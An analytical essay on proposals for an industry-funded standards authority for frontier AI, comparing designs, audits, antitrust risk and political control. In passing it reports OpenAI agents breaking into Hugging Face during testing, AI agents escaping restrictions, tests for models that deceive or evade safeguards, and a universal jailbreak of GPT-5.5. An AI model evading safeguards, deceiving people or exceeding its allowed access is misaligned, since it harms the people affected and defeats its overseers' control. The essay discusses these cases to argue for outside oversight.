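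AI developers could therefore make good progress by themselves on standards they all want, such as a common format for incident reports or a shared way to describe test results. These standards would also help regulators compare companies. Rules that require a developer to delay a profitable model are more like pollution limits, and the chemical industry's record gives little reason to expect companies to follow them unless an outsider can check compliance and punish violations.

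## Would an industry-funded standards authority work for AI?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a private authority that would write safety standards for frontier AI developers, including themselves. They are basing it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but FINRA has compulsory membership and a public supervisor, and the AI authority may start with neither. The plan began in summer 2026 as a proposal for a body under federal supervision, and within about ten weeks the companies were planning to go ahead without the government.

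### Hassabis's proposal

Google suggested the idea in a policy paper in June, but it drew wide attention only on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asks the United States to create a standards body that would test the most capable models before release.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily share a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Together with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, the body would test whether the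 model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

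Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. He wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board. He does not say who would appoint them, how many seats companies would get or which federal agency would supervise the body.

A review just before release would miss some of the risks that worry people most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still training and testing them, so a review in the 30 days before release would have come too late. Thirty days is also short, given that METR spent eleven weeks on one question at Anthropic.

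The benchmark threshold could also cause trouble once a failed test can keep a model off the US market, because a developer whose model is just above the threshold would have a reason to make it score slightly lower. Hassabis thinks developers will want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab", and that may be true while the review is voluntary.

### How the body lost its supervisor

Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end" and described his talks with the administration as very positive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported quick support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg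 reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

A draft executive order to create the body stalled. It was the second draft order on frontier models to meet industry resistance in 2026. In May, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to postpone an earlier order on model oversight, according to unnamed people quoted in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. President Trump signed a version of that earlier order in June, but it created no new body.

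The account of what happened to the second draft also comes from unnamed sources. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises The Information's reporting that the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

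If these accounts are right, the three companies had asked for public oversight, and the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia helped to block it. That leaves less reason to suspect that the July proposal was a trick to get an unsupervised body, though it doesn't make such a body any stronger.

### What the companies have announced

OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. According to an AFP story in Digital Journal, the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. Nearly all other details come from unnamed sources.

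| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a body modelled on FINRA | OpenAI, on the record |
| The name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed sources, who call it tentative |
| Launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| Standards for outside testing before release, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | Unnamed sources |
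| Whether the authority would test models itself | Undecided, according to unnamed sources |
| Who would have to belong | Undecided, according to unnamed sources |
| Who would pay, and how much | Nothing announced |
| What it could do to a company that broke the rules | Nothing announced |

The authority would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). This could be useful because companies have found vague promises easy to keep.

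The accounts differ slightly on who might lead the authority. 金融界 reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists him among several people under discussion for the top posts, including President Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the companies.

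The possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well. But METR has found more fault with developers' safety claims than any other outsider, and it would struggle more to criticise the authority's standards if Barnes had helped write them. Christiano would help set rules for a company whose foundation he helps govern.

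On 28 September, Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. The next day the three companies joined the White House accord. The authority appears not to have launched by early December.

### What five developers want

The planned authority is a compromise between companies that ask for quite different things in their policy papers. Pielemeier and colleagues compared five of these papers.

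Anthropic wants a federal agency that can test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It would assign assessors to companies at random and make developers report the theft of model weights within 15 days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as an aviation regulator for AI that could block releases from the first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews.

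OpenAI proposes building up CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, but does not say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI asks Congress to base a national law on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which it calls "reverse federalism". Khan (2026) notes that the blueprint would write pending as well as existing state laws into federal law.

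Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) is the closest plan to what the three companies are now building. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency could overrule. Any company that had developed a frontier model would have to join. Before releasing a significantly new model, a company would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would check this once a year.

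The audits would be weak at first. Auditors would get a predefined set of documents, "such as model cards", the technical summaries that developers publish with their models. An auditor who sees mainly model cards learns little that the public doesn't already know. Illinois, by contrast, will give auditors whatever they reasonably need. Google wants auditors to examine the models themselves eventually, once standards exist. A company could also fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence.

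Google supports its case with a list of private bodies that enforce binding rules under government supervision. One of them, the American Medical Association, is a poor example because most American doctors do not belong to it and state boards decide who may practise. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the broader criticism that Google, by reserving special rules for national security risks, is helping to decide which harms lawmakers take seriously.

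Microsoft's fullest proposal, from 2023, called for a regulator that would license both the most capable models and the data centres used to train them. This is stricter than anything Google or OpenAI now suggests. Nadella and Suleyman have since endorsed Hassabis's plan, so the 2023 proposal may no longer reflect what Microsoft wants.

Meta rejects review before release. Zuckerberg instead proposes that companies give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. This goes further than Google's plan in one respect, because officials would see a model months before the public did, but they would have no power to act on what they saw. His essay does not mention outside audits, although the White House accord he signed includes them.

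### Private regulators with a public licence

Several rival designs would use more than one private body. In Hadfield and Clark's "regulatory markets", the government would license private regulators and hold them responsible for results, such as keeping the rate at which a model gives dangerous help below a maximum. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper and better ways to achieve those results. Officials would not have to write technical tests, but they would have to measure results, which is hard when the desired result is that no catastrophe happens.

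Developers that opted in to private oversight under Ball's plan would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. If the government found that a private body had been careless, it could withdraw the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body known for lax oversight.

Offering developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight works only if they fear those lawsuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict oversight costs a developer $10 million a year. It will join if it would otherwise expect to lose $50 million a year in misuse cases, but not if it would expect to lose $2 million. Legislators who want companies to join therefore have to keep liability strong for those that don't.

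California considered a similar trade in 2025. SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. A developer could have chosen to have one of them certify a model, then used the certificate as a defence in court if the model later injured someone or damaged property. The legislature passed SB 53 that year instead. A later version of SB 813 called the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and put a new state commission in charge of them.

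The defence in the original bill was its biggest weakness. An injured person would have had to overcome a certificate issued by a body the developer had chosen and based on tests the public might never see. Illinois has since done nearly the opposite, requiring audits and providing no such defence.

### A standards board like the one for accounting

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) proposes that one group write the standard and another inspect. His model is the board that writes international accounting standards.

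The accounting profession set up the board's predecessor in 1973, and for about 25 years it was "a club". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the profession gave up control, and board members became full-time, left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not run. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

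In Gadinis's view, AI already has some of the inspectors it needs but no written standard for them to inspect against. A board could start without an act of Congress, which is an advantage because Congress moves slowly. But the accounting profession controlled its own rules for decades before outsiders forced a change. The SEC was able to do so because companies wanted access to American investors. An AI board would need a similarly powerful institution to refuse to recognise weak rules. The EU's AI Office or large government buyers could perhaps do this.

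Standards are also easier to write for accounting than for AI, because accountants agree on the unit of measurement even when they argue about how to value an asset. AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

### Five questions for each design

| Design | Who appoints the board? | Who pays? | Is joining compulsory? | What may it inspect? | Who can overrule it? |
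|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | Not specified | Mostly industry | Voluntary, then a condition of US release | Models, up to 30 days before release | A federal supervisor |
| Google's FARO | Not specified; independent and industry members | Industry | Yes, for frontier developers | Set documents at first, models later | A federal agency |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Not announced | Undecided | Undecided | No public body, as now planned |
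| Regulatory markets | Each private regulator | Developers, as clients | Yes, but developers choose the regulator | Whatever the regulator's rules require | The government, by withdrawing a licence |
| Ball's private bodies | Each private body | Mostly developers | No | Whatever the body's rules require | The government, by withdrawing a licence |
| SB 813 as introduced | Each private organisation | Mostly developers | No | Whatever its approved plan requires | The attorney general, by withdrawing the designation |
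| Independent standards board | A foundation; regulators can veto members | Industry, through the foundation | Only where a law adopts the standard | Nothing; separate auditors inspect | Governments, by declining to adopt the standard |

The planned authority has the most open questions, partly because it is the only one that its founders are actually trying to build. They could still settle those questions well, for example by publishing a rule that people without ties to any developer hold most of the board seats. But they cannot give the authority power over a company that refuses to join or decides to leave.

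Without that power, the authority could still help, for example by setting a competence test for auditors, since Illinois will require audits before anyone has agreed on what auditors should know. But a member could leave as soon as a failed test delayed a profitable model.

### Which checks need an outsider?

A developer can do much of the routine testing itself. Making a false claim about how often a model refuses dangerous requests is risky, because once the model is public, anyone with an account can repeat many of the tests and publish different results.

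An outside check matters more where nobody else can repeat the work, such as when failed tests or escapes by AI agents appear only in the company's records. Secret tests also need an outsider, because a developer cannot hide a test from itself. Judging whether a model has crossed a vague threshold needs one too, because the developer stands to lose money if it decides that the model has.

Recent experience suggests that outside testers do find flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards on almost any subject. In spring 2026 four developers gave METR a month with unreleased models. Gadinis, who recounts both cases, points out that the companies already had elaborate internal procedures. However, they could not provide independent confirmation that they had followed them.

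How much a certificate should cover is harder to settle. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that the science of testing is too immature to certify a particular model, which may change the following week anyway. They would certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead. This approach respects the limits of the science, but certifying management systems in the chemical industry had no detectable effect on pollution. An AI certifier would have to check what the monitoring finds, such as the number of escapes each month, as well as whether a monitoring system exists.

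The authority would be a prime target for infiltration by foreign spies because it would have early access to every leading model. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in the US government, want rules for handling secret findings to be set before there are any. They suggest public ratings, confidential reports to the developer and classified details for officials.

### The charge of a cartel

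Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, has accused the leading companies of forming a "cartel". 李 reports a similar worry inside the industry, that the authority could become a barrier to competitors and that open-source developers especially would struggle to help write the standards.

The obvious reply to the cartel objection is that the standards would mostly burden the companies that write them. A cartel limits what its members sell in order to raise prices, but a safety standard that slowed down three developers and exempted everyone else would help their rivals. Unnamed sources expect Meta and many open-model developers to fall outside the first round of assessments.

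But an exemption may not last, since the authority would also write the benchmarks that determine which models are exempt. And an exempt company might need a certificate anyway if banks and government agencies began to insist on one. If a certificate cost $20 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on it, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. That difference could drive small competitors out of a market even if the authority's founders intended no harm.

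Cohere's objection is therefore a good reason to change the design. The authority could scale its fees to revenue, admit any developer that meets published criteria, let rejected companies appeal and reserve seats for developers of open models, as Hassabis suggested. If the founders refused these changes, they would find it much harder to answer the charge that the authority is a cartel.

### Antitrust law

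US antitrust law lets competitors write technical standards together, but courts look closely at how they do it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a private association's model electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the leading steel pipe maker from antitrust liability.

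The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentions would be even riskier. An agreement among competitors to hold back their best products closely resembles an agreement to restrict output, which competition law treats as one of the most serious violations. The companies would argue that their purpose was safety, but courts have often been unsympathetic to competitors who claim that competition itself is dangerous.

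A 2004 law reduces the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face if they notify the government and follow open, balanced procedures. The law does not protect the companies that take part, but they can ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it intends to challenge their plan. Requesting that letter would be a sensible first step for the authority.

Public supervision would help more. Courts have held that antitrust law gives way in some areas where the SEC actively regulates the same conduct. The three companies dropped government oversight from their plan, which makes it quicker to launch but easier to challenge in court. An authority that only publishes test methods should be fairly safe from such challenges, but one that tells members when they may release a model probably needs an act of Congress.

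### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient, so Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work by who pays for it. Funders outside the industry would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Developers would have to commit both money and access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

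They do not say who would provide the outside money. A compulsory levy might work nearly as well, since a company gains no influence from a payment it cannot withhold.

Good evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with 473 factories. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the second group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories in that group then polluted less.

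Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random fits this evidence, while the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor, does not. The comparison with pollution audits has limits, because an inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney twice and get a similar number, whereas two competent evaluators might disagree in good faith about whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon. Repeat checks would still catch an auditor who had left out results or skipped the work.

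### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

If developers choose their regulator, a strict regulator may lose clients. This problem is worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. A regulator with thousands of clients can survive losing one, but a regulator with two or three could go out of business if OpenAI or Google left.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly. This should work for harms that happen often enough for officials to compare regulators' records, but it would work poorly for catastrophes. For example, two regulators might each oversee five developers. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a one in 400 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and each of the lenient regulator's clients has a one in 200 chance. On average, the first disaster would happen after about 80 years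 under the strict regulator and about 40 years under the lenient one, which is too long for officials to wait to find out which regulator is lenient.

Governments would have to judge regulators by smaller failures, such as agents that escape their restrictions or safeguards that break under attack, and retest some certified models themselves. This would require staff as skilled as the regulators' own. A government that had such staff could do much of the regulating directly, though it would still save effort by checking a sample of models instead of all of them.

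A single authority avoids this competition, but developers cannot switch to another if it is unfair or incompetent, and they have no other authority to compare it with.

### Political control of a public agency

Gadinis objects to a public agency, which many people would prefer to any of these private bodies, because the President would control it. By his account, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. An official with the power to block a model's release could then be fired for blocking a favored company's model, or for refusing to block a competitor's. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

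Political control is a real danger, but the government already has much of this influence without an agency. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and widened access in July, after the federal government had given its approval. A statute with written criteria would at least let a company challenge a refusal in court, so political control is a stronger objection to the current informal arrangement than to a well-drafted law.

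Private bodies are also subject to political pressure. Under the Treasury's version of the FINRA plan, the authority would report to a Treasury official, whom the President can dismiss. American courts also generally expect a public agency to make the final decision when a private body exercises government power over companies. An authority that could keep a model off the market would therefore need a public official overseeing it, and the President could pressure that official.

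Even boards with considerable formal independence sometimes give way to political pressure. At a public hearing in March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress demanded that the private board behind US accounting standards let banks value troubled assets more generously. The board changed its rules three weeks later. Because the hearing was public, investors at least knew where the pressure came from. A law creating an AI authority could provide the same openness by requiring any official who overrules the authority to publish the decision and the reasons, leaving out only dangerous technical details.
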